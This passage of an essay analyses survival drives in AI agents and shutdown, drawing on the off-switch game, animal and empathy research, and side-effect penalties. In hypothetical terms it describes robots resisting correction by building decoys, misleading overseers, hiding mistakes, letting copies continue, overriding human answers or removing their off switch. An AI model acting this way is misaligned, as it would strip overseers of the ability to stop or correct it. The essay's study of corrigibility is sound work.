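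Designers could try to train the robot to dislike interfering with its button, but Thornley doubts that they could be sure of the result. A robot that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, mislead the nurse or ask another machine to block it, and an aversion strong enough in training might give way when more is at stake. Thorstad answers that designers need this special aversion only if agents are already inclined to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. That is a fair answer for agents in general, but a survival drive inclines an agent to resist, so Thornley's worry applies in full to agents that have one.

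### When the person might be wrong

The off-switch result also depends on the robot trusting the person's judgement, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that slight doubt can undo it. In its example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 on average if her answer always reflects what she wants.

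Now suppose her answer is sometimes misleading because the assistant mishears her or she is fooling herself. A mistaken "no" loses an average of 45, while a correct one avoids an average loss of only 5. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Neth points out that booking without asking can be better at any error rate above zero if the assistant is confident enough to begin with.

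A survival drive makes this problem worse because the agent needs much less reason to doubt the people in charge of it before it stops listening to them. If Alice's answers were perfect, the assistant would bypass her only if *k* were above 5. But with a *k* of 4, booking without asking becomes the better option once about 0.23% of her answers are misleading, a fifth of the error rate required without the drive.

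An agent can also listen to a human without deferring to her. When 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, the assistant loses nothing by hearing her answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. Neth notes that decision rules that pay special attention to the worst case can even lead an agent to turn down free information, because the information might mislead it. This is awkward for designers who want a cautious agent, since giving more weight to the worst case is an obvious way to make one.

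People make mistakes, and an agent shouldn't defer to everyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out when the robot should wait for a person's decision, whatever the robot believes and whatever pattern human errors follow, and finds that the answer depends on only five statistics. But Neth objects that the robot has to supply those beliefs. The game was meant to keep people safe even if designers failed to specify what people want. If the robot's starting beliefs about what people want can lead it to ignore people, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is probably just as hard.

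### What the robot would count as itself

An animal's body, memories and motives all end together, so natural selection never acted on the survival of one apart from the others. In a machine, they can end separately. A survival drive in a robot might therefore protect the running process (the program active at the moment), the weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that store what the robot has learned), its memory of what has happened to it, or its goals.

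Each version would respond differently to the things that people do to machines.

| What the robot protects | A pause of an hour | Restoring yesterday's backup | Retraining | A successor with the same goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running process | Loss | Loss | Loss if it needs a restart | Loss |
| Weights | No loss | No loss if they haven't changed since | Loss | No loss if the hospital keeps the old ones |
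| Memory | No loss | Loss of a day | No loss if its records survive | Loss unless the successor inherits them |
| Goals | Short delay | No loss | Loss if its goals change | No loss |

A robot that protected only its running process would be the hardest to pause, but it might accept any change to its goals that let it keep running. A robot that protected its goals might let a successor replace it but resist retraining. People could therefore test this second robot's off switch hundreds of times without finding out that they couldn't correct it.

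Designers may not know whether an agent values the survival of its process, its memory or its goals. In most simulations, all three end together when a run ends, so a reward for staying on doesn't favour any one of them. The only way to find out is to separate them, for example by offering the agent a choice between an hour's pause and a small change to its goals.

*Human Control* (2023) counts an AI system as shut down only if any subagents have stopped too, and distinguishes the system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. A robot that protected its goals could satisfy the nurse by stopping while another program, such as a copy of itself, carried on with its plan. A robot that protected its running process would not have this reason to start another program, because a copy's survival would not keep the original running.

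### Stops that people can undo

Death is permanent for an animal, so the formula for the cost of predation correctly treats a gerbil that an owl catches as losing *F*, its entire expected future. Many shutdowns take away only a little of a robot's running time, but a robot that copied the gerbil's fear would treat every shutdown as the loss of its entire future.

Suppose a robot expects to run for another 1,000 days, and the hospital wants to switch it off for one day. If there is a 1% chance that nobody switches it back on, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11 days. A robot that treated the stop as death would count the loss as 1,000 days, roughly 90 times too many. In the off-switch game, this would raise *k* from 11 to 1,000, and the nurse could no longer correct harms between those two values.

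Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the chance that the robot never restarts. If that chance fell to 0.1%, the expected loss would be about two days. Reliable ways of restoring a machine therefore give it less reason to resist shutdown, provided it expects them to work.

People do reverse such stops. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so on June 12 it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1. In the meantime, the company had trained a separate filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic was withdrawing access, not shutting down an agent that resisted, but the case shows that a sudden and complete stop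 can last less than three weeks.

The law does little to guarantee a restart. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully set out what people must preserve or when operation may resume.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* dates the announcement to November 4. The company says it doesn't want to rule out any options permanently. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, which includes an interview about the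 model's view of its own retirement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* adds that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again, but it gives no date.

The commitment to store weights makes retirement reversible for a model that protects its weights, but a running process still ends. The commitment also does not reassure a model that objects to being retrained, unless the version from before the retraining had already been released or put to significant use. A model that protected its goals might not care about stored weights that nobody runs. The promise is sensible and inexpensive to keep, but it would remove only some of the reasons a model with a survival drive could have for resisting.

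Some stops should be permanent, for instance when a machine is dangerous and nobody can repair it, though people could still keep a copy that nobody runs. More often, people can undo the stop but not the harm that continuing might cause. An hour's pause delays a few of the hospital's deliveries, while a crushed drip line may kill somebody. A robot that assessed both correctly would usually stop when in doubt, but one with a copied fear of death would treat its own pause as worse than the harm.

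### When the overseer looks like the danger

If the robot's designers counted every stop as a catastrophe, the fear model from the last section would learn to fear a hand on the switch. A nurse usually walks over before reaching for the switch, and usually does so after noticing a mistake, so the model could learn to fear those earlier events too. Eventually the robot might avoid being watched or hide its mistakes, long before anyone reaches for the switch.

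Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' mathematics shows what goes wrong here. Suppose that the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from waiting for the person is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(*C*)

π′ measures how closely the person's decision follows the true value of the action, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch triggered at random. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge. A robot that has learned to see the nurse as a hazard counts only the second term. In the bed example, a nurse who pressed the switch at random 30% of the time would reduce the value of waiting from 7 to 0.7, less than the 1 the robot gets by acting at once.

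An agent without a survival drive can still avoid correction if the correction is unfamiliar. For example, a robot trained to back away from surprises will back away from a new engineer who arrives with a tool and a procedure it has never encountered, because its prediction error is high. The engineer can't correct it until that error falls.

Researchers disagree about whether agents would resist shutdown in situations their training didn't cover. Thorstad discusses an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation, rewards that favour shutdown are then no more likely than rewards that favour some other state the agent can keep returning to. If there are many such states, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that agents don't learn this way.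 An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one, and an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests should honour new ones too.

His reply is convincing for agents that generalise well. But a danger signal based on novelty is designed to make an agent treat unfamiliar things differently. The robot might let the usual nurse use the usual switch but retreat from a stranger trying to do the same thing.

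Practice should help, because a robot that had met many kinds of stops and corrections during training would find fewer of them surprising. The rats near Warsaw, similarly, took new spices without delay by the third day. Thorstad agrees that training should include plenty of experience with shutdown requests. But a robot used to strangers switching it off will also let a thief do it, so the hospital would have to teach it who is allowed to.

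The robot's response to surprise also affects how easily the engineer can shut it down. Heinrich's ravens pecked a strange carcass and flew off, which is sensible for a bird, but a robot that fled would be harder to reach for repairs. A robot that put down anything it was carrying and stood still when surprised would be just as cautious, and the engineer could walk up to it and press the switch.

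## Whether care for others requires something to lose

Leaving the survival drive out of a hospital robot would avoid most of these problems, but some researchers think it would also remove the robot's only real reason to be careful with patients. They argue that a machine with nothing of its own to lose can't care what happens to anyone else. If they are right, designers may not be able to build a robot that both cares about patients and is easy to switch off.

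### The argument from vulnerability

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that feelings arise from the body's efforts to keep itself in a condition compatible with life. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), he and Kingson Man suggested that a machine might begin to care about what it does if it, too, had a fragile body to look after. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), the two joined Leonardo Christov-Moore and others in warning that a machine might understand suffering and be unmoved by it.

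Both people and robots can use the ability to predict pain to help or to harm. For example, a robot may be able to tell from a patient's face that turning him over hurts him. It could use this knowledge to turn him more gently, or to work out how much it must hurt him before he stops pressing the call button.

Both sides agree that understanding suffering is not enough to make an agent prevent it, but they disagree about where the motive can come from. The researchers who stress vulnerability think it has to develop from the agent's concern for its own condition, while their opponents think designers can supply it directly.

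Christov-Moore and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, explain how concern for oneself could grow into concern for others:

1. A physical agent is part of the world it acts in, so the world can damage its sensors, its motors and the program that controls it. Unless the agent works to prevent this, it drifts towards a terminal state from which it can't recover.
2. The agent therefore needs a drive to maintain itself.
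3. The best way to keep going for a long time in an unpredictable world is to keep many options open. The paper measures this by *empowerment*, which is roughly how much the agent's actions can influence what happens next. A terminal state has an empowerment of zero, because every action there has the same result.
4. Other agents can add to these options or take them away. When agents depend on one another, cooperation usually opens up more options than conflict, so an agent benefits from keeping others capable.
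5. An agent that is part of the world has no fixed boundary between itself and everything else. It can come to treat partners that reliably coordinate with it as part of itself, and look after them accordingly.

The claim that a fragile agent needs a drive to maintain itself confuses needing maintenance with needing a motive to provide it oneself. Physical robots wear out, but someone else can have the motive to service them, as the owner of a delivery van does. Animals have the motive themselves because nobody else would have looked after their ancestors, whereas a hospital can look after its own robots.

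The idea of keeping options open is more worrying. Christov-Moore and his colleagues say that one way an agent can preserve itself is to control as much as possible of what affects its condition, which in a hospital includes the staff. An off switch that someone else controls limits the robot's options, so a robot that maximizes empowerment has a reason to remove the switch before anyone tries to use it.

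### From needing others to caring for them

Suppose each person adds to or subtracts from the robot's empowerment, and helping someone uses up 5 units of it. A technician who keeps the motors working adds 30, so the robot helps her. An unconscious patient adds 0.1, so the robot doesn't help him. An engineer who has come to restrict the robot's movement would take away 20, so the robot would gain by obstructing her.

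The hospital patients who most need care can do the least for a robot. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that preserving others' ability to act becomes instrumentally valuable, but help given for that reason lasts only as long as the other person is useful. If the robot learned to repair its own motors, the technician might be worth less to it than the 5 units it takes to help her. The robot's concern for people would then weaken as it became more capable, which is when people would most need that concern.

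Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that an agent with a long enough future should rarely treat others as rivals. An agent that restricts everyone around it may gain a little now but lose the much wider range of things it could have done with their help. This is a good argument for cooperating with people who have something to offer, but it barely applies to the unconscious patient. It also depends on the robot continuing to need people, which its designers can't guarantee.

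"Animal Caution as a Model for AI Agents: The Problem of Self-Preservation" relies on the blurred boundary between self and world to turn usefulness into care. This is partly plausible, since people and other social animals quickly come to identify with those who move in time with them or imitate them. But reliability and coordination are strange tests of whom to look after. A delirious patient or a newborn baby would fail both, yet most parents care more about their baby than about their most reliable colleague. Nor does an agent always treat parts of itself kindly, since people have gangrenous toes amputated to save their own lives.

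The same paper argues that an agent which has lived with losses it can't undo should learn to avoid drastic actions, even when they promise a large reward. This caution would be useful in a hospital robot if it covered the patient's losses. But crushing a drip line is irreversible for the patient and leaves most of the robot's own options open, so a general dislike of losing its own options wouldn't extend to the patient's.

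The authors accept the risk that a vulnerable agent will resist shutdown or correction because they think an agent powerful enough to reshape the world, but with no stake in it, may be more dangerous. They also think a vulnerable agent may be more willing to accept correction, because it shares some of our priorities and we can understand what it wants.

The point about understanding is fair, since a nurse can guess what a robot with a nearly empty battery is likely to do, but not what a machine with completely alien goals would do. Shared priorities are less reassuring, because two people in the water with one life jacket share a priority and still compete. In the off-switch game, vulnerability adds a *k*, the value the robot places on still running afterwards. Vulnerability makes the robot easier to correct only if it also makes the robot care more about harm to people or about their requests,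 and by enough to outweigh *k*. The paper measures neither effect. It also compares vulnerable agents only with agents that have no stake in the world, leaving out agents that care about people but not about their own continuation.

### The food-sharing experiment

The paper's most direct evidence about care comes from a series of simulations in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024). Yoshida and Man took their idea from studies of brown capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none.

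In the simplest environment, one agent, the Possessor, has food and the other, the Partner, has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. Energy falls from high to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step and returns to high only when the agent eats. At every step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. If either agent goes 10 steps with low energy, the run ends for both.

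The Possessor earns reward by reducing its drive, as in other homeostatic learning. Its own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. In two of the four conditions, the experimenters added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

*D* = *D*_self + 0.5 × *D*_partner

They also varied whether the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
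|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner was low |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner was low |

Across 20 repetitions of each condition, runs stayed short in the first two conditions and became long in the other two. Information about the Partner made the Possessor's help more accurate, but only when the Possessor already had a reason to help. This supports the warning about machines that understand suffering and ignore it, but the result was almost certain in this environment. Yoshida and Man show that eating is always the best choice for the Possessor's own energy, so an agent that cares only about its own energy has no use for information about the Partner.

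They then tried two harder environments. In one, the Possessor moves along a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the Partner stuck at the left. To help, the Possessor has to collect food, carry it across and hand it over. In the other, both agents roam an open field and can feed themselves or each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and accidents occasionally disable a healthy agent. A disabled agent can recover only if the other brings it food. Again, the agents helped only when a partner's drive counted in their own.

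In the experiment, the Partner's starvation ended the run for both agents. But a homeostatic agent close to its set level loses no reward when a run ends, so a well-fed Possessor had almost nothing to lose if the Partner starved. The experiment therefore seems to be weak evidence that needing a partner isn't enough to make an agent look after it. With a survival bonus of 1 per step and the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the Possessor could have lost up to 100 in discounted reward when the run ended, which would have given it a strong reason to feed the Partner. That reason would disappear if the Partner's starvation no longer ended the run.

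In the open field, the agents did need each other, but they were probably too short-sighted to act on that need. An agent had only about a 5% chance of an accident in the next 100 steps, and it discounted a reward 300 steps away to about a twentieth of its value, so a favour that might be returned much later was worth very little. Christov-Moore and colleagues make their claim about agents that plan over long periods, so these simulations don't refute it.

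The experiments don't support the claim either. The experimenters gave the Possessor concern for the Partner by adding a term to the formula, so this concern did not develop out of the Possessor's concern for itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe this as extending the self to include another, but the formula fits an agent with two separate concerns just as well.

The experiment also cannot show that an agent needs concern for itself to help others, because all four conditions included *D*_self. Testing this would require a fifth condition, with *D* = *D*_partner, to see whether the agent still helps.

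The formula shows how the two concerns interact. In the five-position environment, the drive is the square of the energy level, a meal adds 0.1, and the Possessor gives the Partner's drive half the weight of its own. If the Possessor is at −0.2, eating reduces its own drive by 0.03. If the Partner is at −0.3, passing the meal reduces the Partner's drive by 0.05, which counts for 0.025, so the Possessor eats. If the Partner is at −0.4, passing counts for 0.035, so the Possessor shares. If we ignore later steps, the Possessor shares only when the Partner is nearly twice as hungry as it is. In this formula, the agent's concern for itself only competes with its concern for the Partner and does not contribute to it.

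### Rats that protect other rats

Simulated agents have only the motives programmers give them, so people who emphasize vulnerability can reasonably point to animals instead. Every animal that cares for another also has its own life to lose. Mother rats are a good case because they have to choose between protecting themselves and protecting their pups.

In *Freezing suppression by oxytocin in central amygdala allows alternate defensive behaviours* (2017), Rickenbacher, Perry and colleagues taught mother rats to fear the smell of peppermint by pairing it with foot shocks. The next day the mothers smelled peppermint again, either alone or with their pups. The mothers' pups were either 4 to 6 days old or about three weeks old, making four groups of eight mothers.

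A rat that can't escape danger usually freezes, which may keep a predator from noticing it. Mothers tested alone froze for 81 to 86% of the time after the smell arrived, while mothers with pups froze for less than 1%. Mothers with very young pups spent 45% of the time dealing with the threat, mostly by pushing bedding towards the tube the smell came from. Those with older pups spent 72% of the time in contact with their pups, nursing or grooming them.

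Meyza and Knapska (2017) point out in *Why mother rats protect their children* that freezing can work as a defense for an animal on its own but not for a mother with young offspring. The hormone oxytocin appears to switch off freezing in mothers. When experimenters used a drug to block oxytocin in the central amygdala, a brain area that controls fear responses, mothers that had learned to fear a smell froze 60 to 63% of the time even with their pups beside them. In mothers that had not learned to fear the smell, the drug had no clear effect on how long they spent with their pups.

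The mothers learned from painful shocks that peppermint was dangerous, which supports the idea that vulnerability helps an animal protect others. But to protect the pups they also had to stop protecting themselves in the usual way, and a separate mechanism, not the shocks, made them do that. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that care is simply self-protection extended to others.

In a further test, the experimenters swapped pups of different ages between mothers. Mothers who had recently given birth kept confronting the threat even when given older pups. Mothers who had given birth earlier confronted it more when given very young pups. So the response depends partly on the mother's internal state and partly on the pups, and presumably not on any calculation of what the pups could do for her.

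Rats sometimes avoid hurting unrelated adults too. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) let rats choose between two levers that delivered sugar pellets. Once a rat had shown a preference, its preferred lever also began to give a one-second shock to a rat in the next compartment. In most versions of the experiment, the choosing rat had felt four such shocks itself a day or so earlier. The experimenters counted how many rats clearly switched away from their preferred lever.

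| Condition | Rats that switched |
|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocks a cage mate | 9 of 24 |
| Nobody receives a shock | 1 of 14 |
| Cage mate receives shocks whatever the rat does | 0 of 8 |
| The rat pressing the lever has never felt a shock | 2 of 14 |
| The other rat is a stranger | 2 of 12 |
| Harmful lever gives 2 pellets, the other gives 1 | 3 of 7 |
| Harmful lever gives 3 pellets, the other gives 1 | 0 of 11 |

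The rats gave up one pellet to spare their neighbour, but not two. The groups are small, and even in the main condition most rats carried on as before. The average preference for the harmful lever fell by about as much when the neighbour was a stranger as when it was a cage mate, so the concern wasn't limited to familiar rats. In the control group, neighbours received shocks whichever lever the rats pressed, and the rats didn't change levers. This shows that rats changed levers because their own choice caused the distress, not because of the distress alone.

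*Exploring rodent prosociality*, a review of this research, describes a later version by Hess and colleagues in which the harmless lever gave no food. Female rats tended to deliver more shocks for food than males did. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no sex difference, so the strength of the effect seems to depend on what the rat has to give up.

The rats that had never felt a shock are the best evidence here for the vulnerability argument. They switched no more often than chance would predict, which suggests that having felt pain makes another's pain matter more. But they clearly differed from the experienced rats only in the first of three sessions. More importantly, the two groups had the same amount to lose, since both had bodies that could feel pain and lives that could end. The experienced rats knew what a shock was like, and perhaps recognised it more readily in their neighbour.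 The experiment therefore shows that experience of harm matters, but not that an agent must have a survival drive to care for others.

A brain region called the anterior cingulate cortex seems to connect a rat's own pain with its pain at another's suffering. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) found cells there that respond both when a rat feels pain and when it watches another rat receive shocks. A program trained to estimate the strength of the shocks from these cells while a rat watched could also estimate the strength of the rat's own pain. When Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues temporarily silenced this region, rats became less willing to give up a lever that shocked another rat. So rats apparently use some of the same brain cells to process their own pain and other rats' pain. It's harder to find out whether an animal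 that felt no pain of its own could still be pained by another's.

### Empathy without pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. If empathy meant re-experiencing one's own pain, these people should have trouble empathizing with others who are in pain.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied how patients born unable to feel pain judge the pain of others. The patients rated verbal descriptions of painful situations much as other people did, and were about as good at recognising pain in faces. But when they watched video clips of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, their ratings were lower and more varied, and they were less upset. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, while in the comparison group empathy and ratings were unrelated. The researchers concluded that a person doesn't necessarily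 need normal experience of pain to empathise with someone else's.

In a study published in 2009, Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people while they watched similar scenes. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that two regions associated with pain, the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. Among the patients only, higher scores on an empathy questionnaire were associated with more activity in regions that people use to take someone else's perspective. Medical Xpress' *I feel your pain* (2009) quotes Danziger as saying that these regions help us understand a feeling we have never had.

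The patients may have been working out what pain must be like for others, whereas most people partly feel it. They may also have been drawing on their experience of grief and social exclusion, which they could feel as well as anyone. Jarrett notes that the same two brain regions respond to these too. The patients could also lose their jobs, families and lives. The research shows that people can care about a kind of harm they have never suffered, but it can't show that someone with nothing to lose would care, because no such person exists.

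*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* gives other reasons for caution about the scans. The insula and cingulate may respond to anything important, not just to pain, and the patients' brains may have developed differently because of their condition. Studies that temporarily change pain sensitivity in healthy people avoid the second problem, and their results favour the vulnerability argument. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) gave 45 people a fake painkiller that reduced their sensitivity to pain, and compared them with 45 people whose sensitivity had not changed. The first group put less physical effort into sparing another person pain and were less likely to help at the lowest level of help on offer.

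Our own pain seems to affect how much we help others, but people who have never felt pain can develop much the same concern in another way. The patients underrated injuries when the victim showed no sign of pain, so a robot that had never felt pain might do the same with a sedated or paralysed person. That would be a failure of its danger signal, which designers could correct by teaching the robot which injuries hurt, without giving it a body to fear for.

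### How evolution built care

Natural selection had to build care for others out of what animals already had, including ways of avoiding pain and death, but this history doesn't show that care requires having something to lose. Given that history, it's not surprising that rats and people use some of the same brain regions for their own suffering and for the suffering of others. The small bones in our middle ear similarly evolved from the jawbones of our distant ancestors, yet a microphone can detect sound without a jaw.

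Defenders of the vulnerability argument can answer that care may be different from hearing. If caring about someone means feeling something on their behalf, and only creatures that can suffer have feelings, then a robot with nothing to lose might act as though it cared without actually caring. This may be true, and the evidence from rats and simulations can't settle it. But the last of the four premises is only that an agent can be cautious on behalf of others without a stake in its own future. A robot that reliably stops when a patient is in danger is cautious in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.

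A second reply is that feelings make care reliable. Christov-Moore and colleagues want care to follow from the conditions of an agent's existence rather than be imposed from outside. An imposed value might fail in a situation nobody planned for, while an agent that knows what it is to be hurt might still recognise that it should stop. That worry is serious, but it applies to the robot's concern for itself as well, because a robot minds a low battery only if its designers have made it do so. They would then have to extend that concern to other people, as Yoshida and Man did with their extra term, and it's not obvious why two imposed values should be more robust than one.

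### Maternal instincts for machines

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton predicted that any sufficiently clever AI agent would soon adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton wanted developers to give such systems maternal instincts, so that they would care for people as a mother cares for her baby. He said a mother and baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one.

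Unlike the vulnerability argument, Hinton's proposal doesn't require a machine to value its own life before it can care about ours. He expects self-preservation to appear anyway, as a means to other goals, and he wants the machine's care for us to be stronger. The mother rats are an encouraging precedent, since their concern for their pups overrode a strong self-protective response. But their brains had a mechanism for this, and according to Entrepreneur, Hinton said he didn't know how to build one for AI.

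Yann LeCun replied that Hinton was offering a simplified version of an idea LeCun had been promoting for years. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes a post in which LeCun proposed building AI systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, along with many simpler ones such as not running people over. He compared the guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

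The two proposals sound similar but differ on obedience. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, Hinton thinks trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, whereas LeCun makes submission one of his main guardrails. A hospital robot built on LeCun's plan would stop when the nurse asked, while one built on Hinton's would stop if it judged that stopping was good for the patient, or perhaps for the nurse.

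A baby has limited control over its mother. It can wake her by crying, but if it reaches for a knife, she takes the knife away. It can't change what she values, and she would be a worse mother if it could. People who want to correct an AI system need more control than a baby has. They need to be able to stop the system when it is sure it knows better, and to change its goals if those turn out to be wrong.

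Hinton offered the reassurance that most caring AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. That would be a valuable safeguard if the designers got the instinct exactly right, but a system with a slightly faulty instinct would have the same reason to keep it. A robot that had learned to keep patients safe by keeping them in bed would see an engineer who wanted to change this as a danger to the patients.

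Parental care is also selective. The honeybees and salmon that die for others do so for relatives, and mother rats will attack an adult male that threatens their pups even when he poses no danger to the mothers themselves. A robot with that instinct might protect one patient by driving away the visitors, or by taking a ventilator from the next bed. Mother rats also become less willing to confront threats as their pups grow up. Designers copying maternal care would have to leave out the favouritism, the aggression and the decline over time, and it isn't clear how much the biology would help them after that. They would mostly be choosing whose interests the robot should serve and how much each should count.

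### Deterrence and bargaining

Another argument for giving machines something to lose is based on agreements rather than care. People who have no affection for one another still keep agreements, partly because they would lose by breaking them. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, apply this reasoning to AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024).

Salib and Goldstein worry that people and highly capable AI systems with different goals could end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer peace to conflict, but each might do better by attacking first, whatever it expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small trades, and the value of future trades would give each a reason to leave the other alone. The rights are meant to protect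 people, so the argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious.

Suppose a robot makes one trade at every step, gains 1 from each, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its trades from now on are worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If stealing would certainly end them, the robot won't steal anything worth less than 100. If it has an even chance of getting caught, the threshold falls to 50. A more impatient robot, with a discount factor of 0.9, values its trades at only 10, so it would steal anything worth more than that even if it were certain to be caught.

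Deterrence therefore works better on agents that value their future, but valuing their future also gives them a reason to resist shutdown. A permanent shutdown would end the robot's trades, just as getting caught stealing would. If nothing else changes, the same 100 is the robot's *k* in the off-switch game, so it will let the nurse switch it off permanently only to prevent harms it rates above 100. To deter larger thefts, the hospital would have to give the robot more to lose, which would make it more resistant to correction. Making the stop temporary and the restart reliable would help, but some stops have to be permanent.

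Rewards and penalties can influence an agent that has no survival drive, as long as it wants something people can give or withhold, such as the chance to finish its deliveries. But a robot that wanted only its patients' recovery would be hard to deter, because no decent hospital would threaten patients to punish a robot. It would also be harder for a thief to bribe than a robot that behaves well in return for rewards, which may accept a better offer from someone else.

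The hospital could try to get the robot to consent to a permanent shutdown, perhaps by promising resources to a project that the robot values. The offer would have to be worth at least 100 to the robot. If it were worth 150, the robot would prefer shutdown to carrying on, and by Thornley's theorem it would then have a reason to get itself switched off, which it might do by misbehaving. The hospital would therefore have to match the offer almost exactly to the value the robot expected from its future, and change it whenever that expectation changed. An agent that is good at bargaining would also have a reason to overstate that value.

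## Specifying caution for others without a survival drive

Two robots can be equally good at spotting danger and still behave differently because they count different harms. Suppose two hospital robots each find an unfamiliar container in a corridor and estimate that it is hazardous with probability 0.1. Moving it at once is worth 5. Asking a nurse first removes the hazard but is worth only 4 because it takes time. One robot counts only harm to itself, and the other counts only harm to people.

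| Who the hazard would hurt, at a loss of 100 | Robot that counts harm to itself | Robot that counts harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander | Moving is worth 5 and asking 4, so it moves the container | Moving is worth 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5 and asking 4, so it asks |
| The robot | Moving is worth −5 and asking 4, so it asks | Moving is worth 5 and asking 4, so it moves the container |

The robot that counts harm to people asks when a bystander is at risk, although its calculation includes nothing about its own future. The last of the four premises is therefore true at least in principle, whether or not we would say that such a robot cares. The robot can ask even if it gives the bystander's loss less than full weight. If it multiplies her loss by a weight *w*, it asks whenever 0.1 × 100 × *w* is more than the 1 it gives up by asking, which is true for any weight above 0.1.

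But this robot's designers already knew who could get hurt and how badly, and nobody can list every such harm for a whole hospital. So researchers have looked for general formulas that make an agent careful about things its designers forgot to mention. Some of these formulas measure damage to the world by what the agent can still do in it, which can again give the agent a reason to protect itself.

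### Penalties for closing off options

A robot carrying medicine may break a bottle on the way, which is a side effect because the task didn't require it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed to penalise such effects by how many possible situations they put out of reach. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × *d*, where β sets the weight of the penalty and

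*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*c*, *s*), 0)

The sum covers all *N* possible states *s* of the world. The current state is *c*, and *b* is a baseline state to compare it with. *R*(*x*, *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1.

Suppose a room contains two bottles, each whole or broken, and the robot can initially reach all four possible states. If it breaks one bottle, it can no longer reach the two states in which that bottle is whole, so *d* is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses three states and *d* is 0.75. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the robot can return to its starting state, would be 1 in both cases, so after breaking one bottle the robot would have no reason to spare the other.

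The simpler penalty failed for this reason in one experiment, where a box blocked the agent's way. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would stay stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Either push made the exact starting position unreachable, so the simpler penalty was the same for both and the agent took the shortcut. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

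The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. An agent that compares the world with its starting state tries to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In a simulated restaurant, one such agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another. One agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoids both problems, although the agent also has to predict the delayed effects of its actions.

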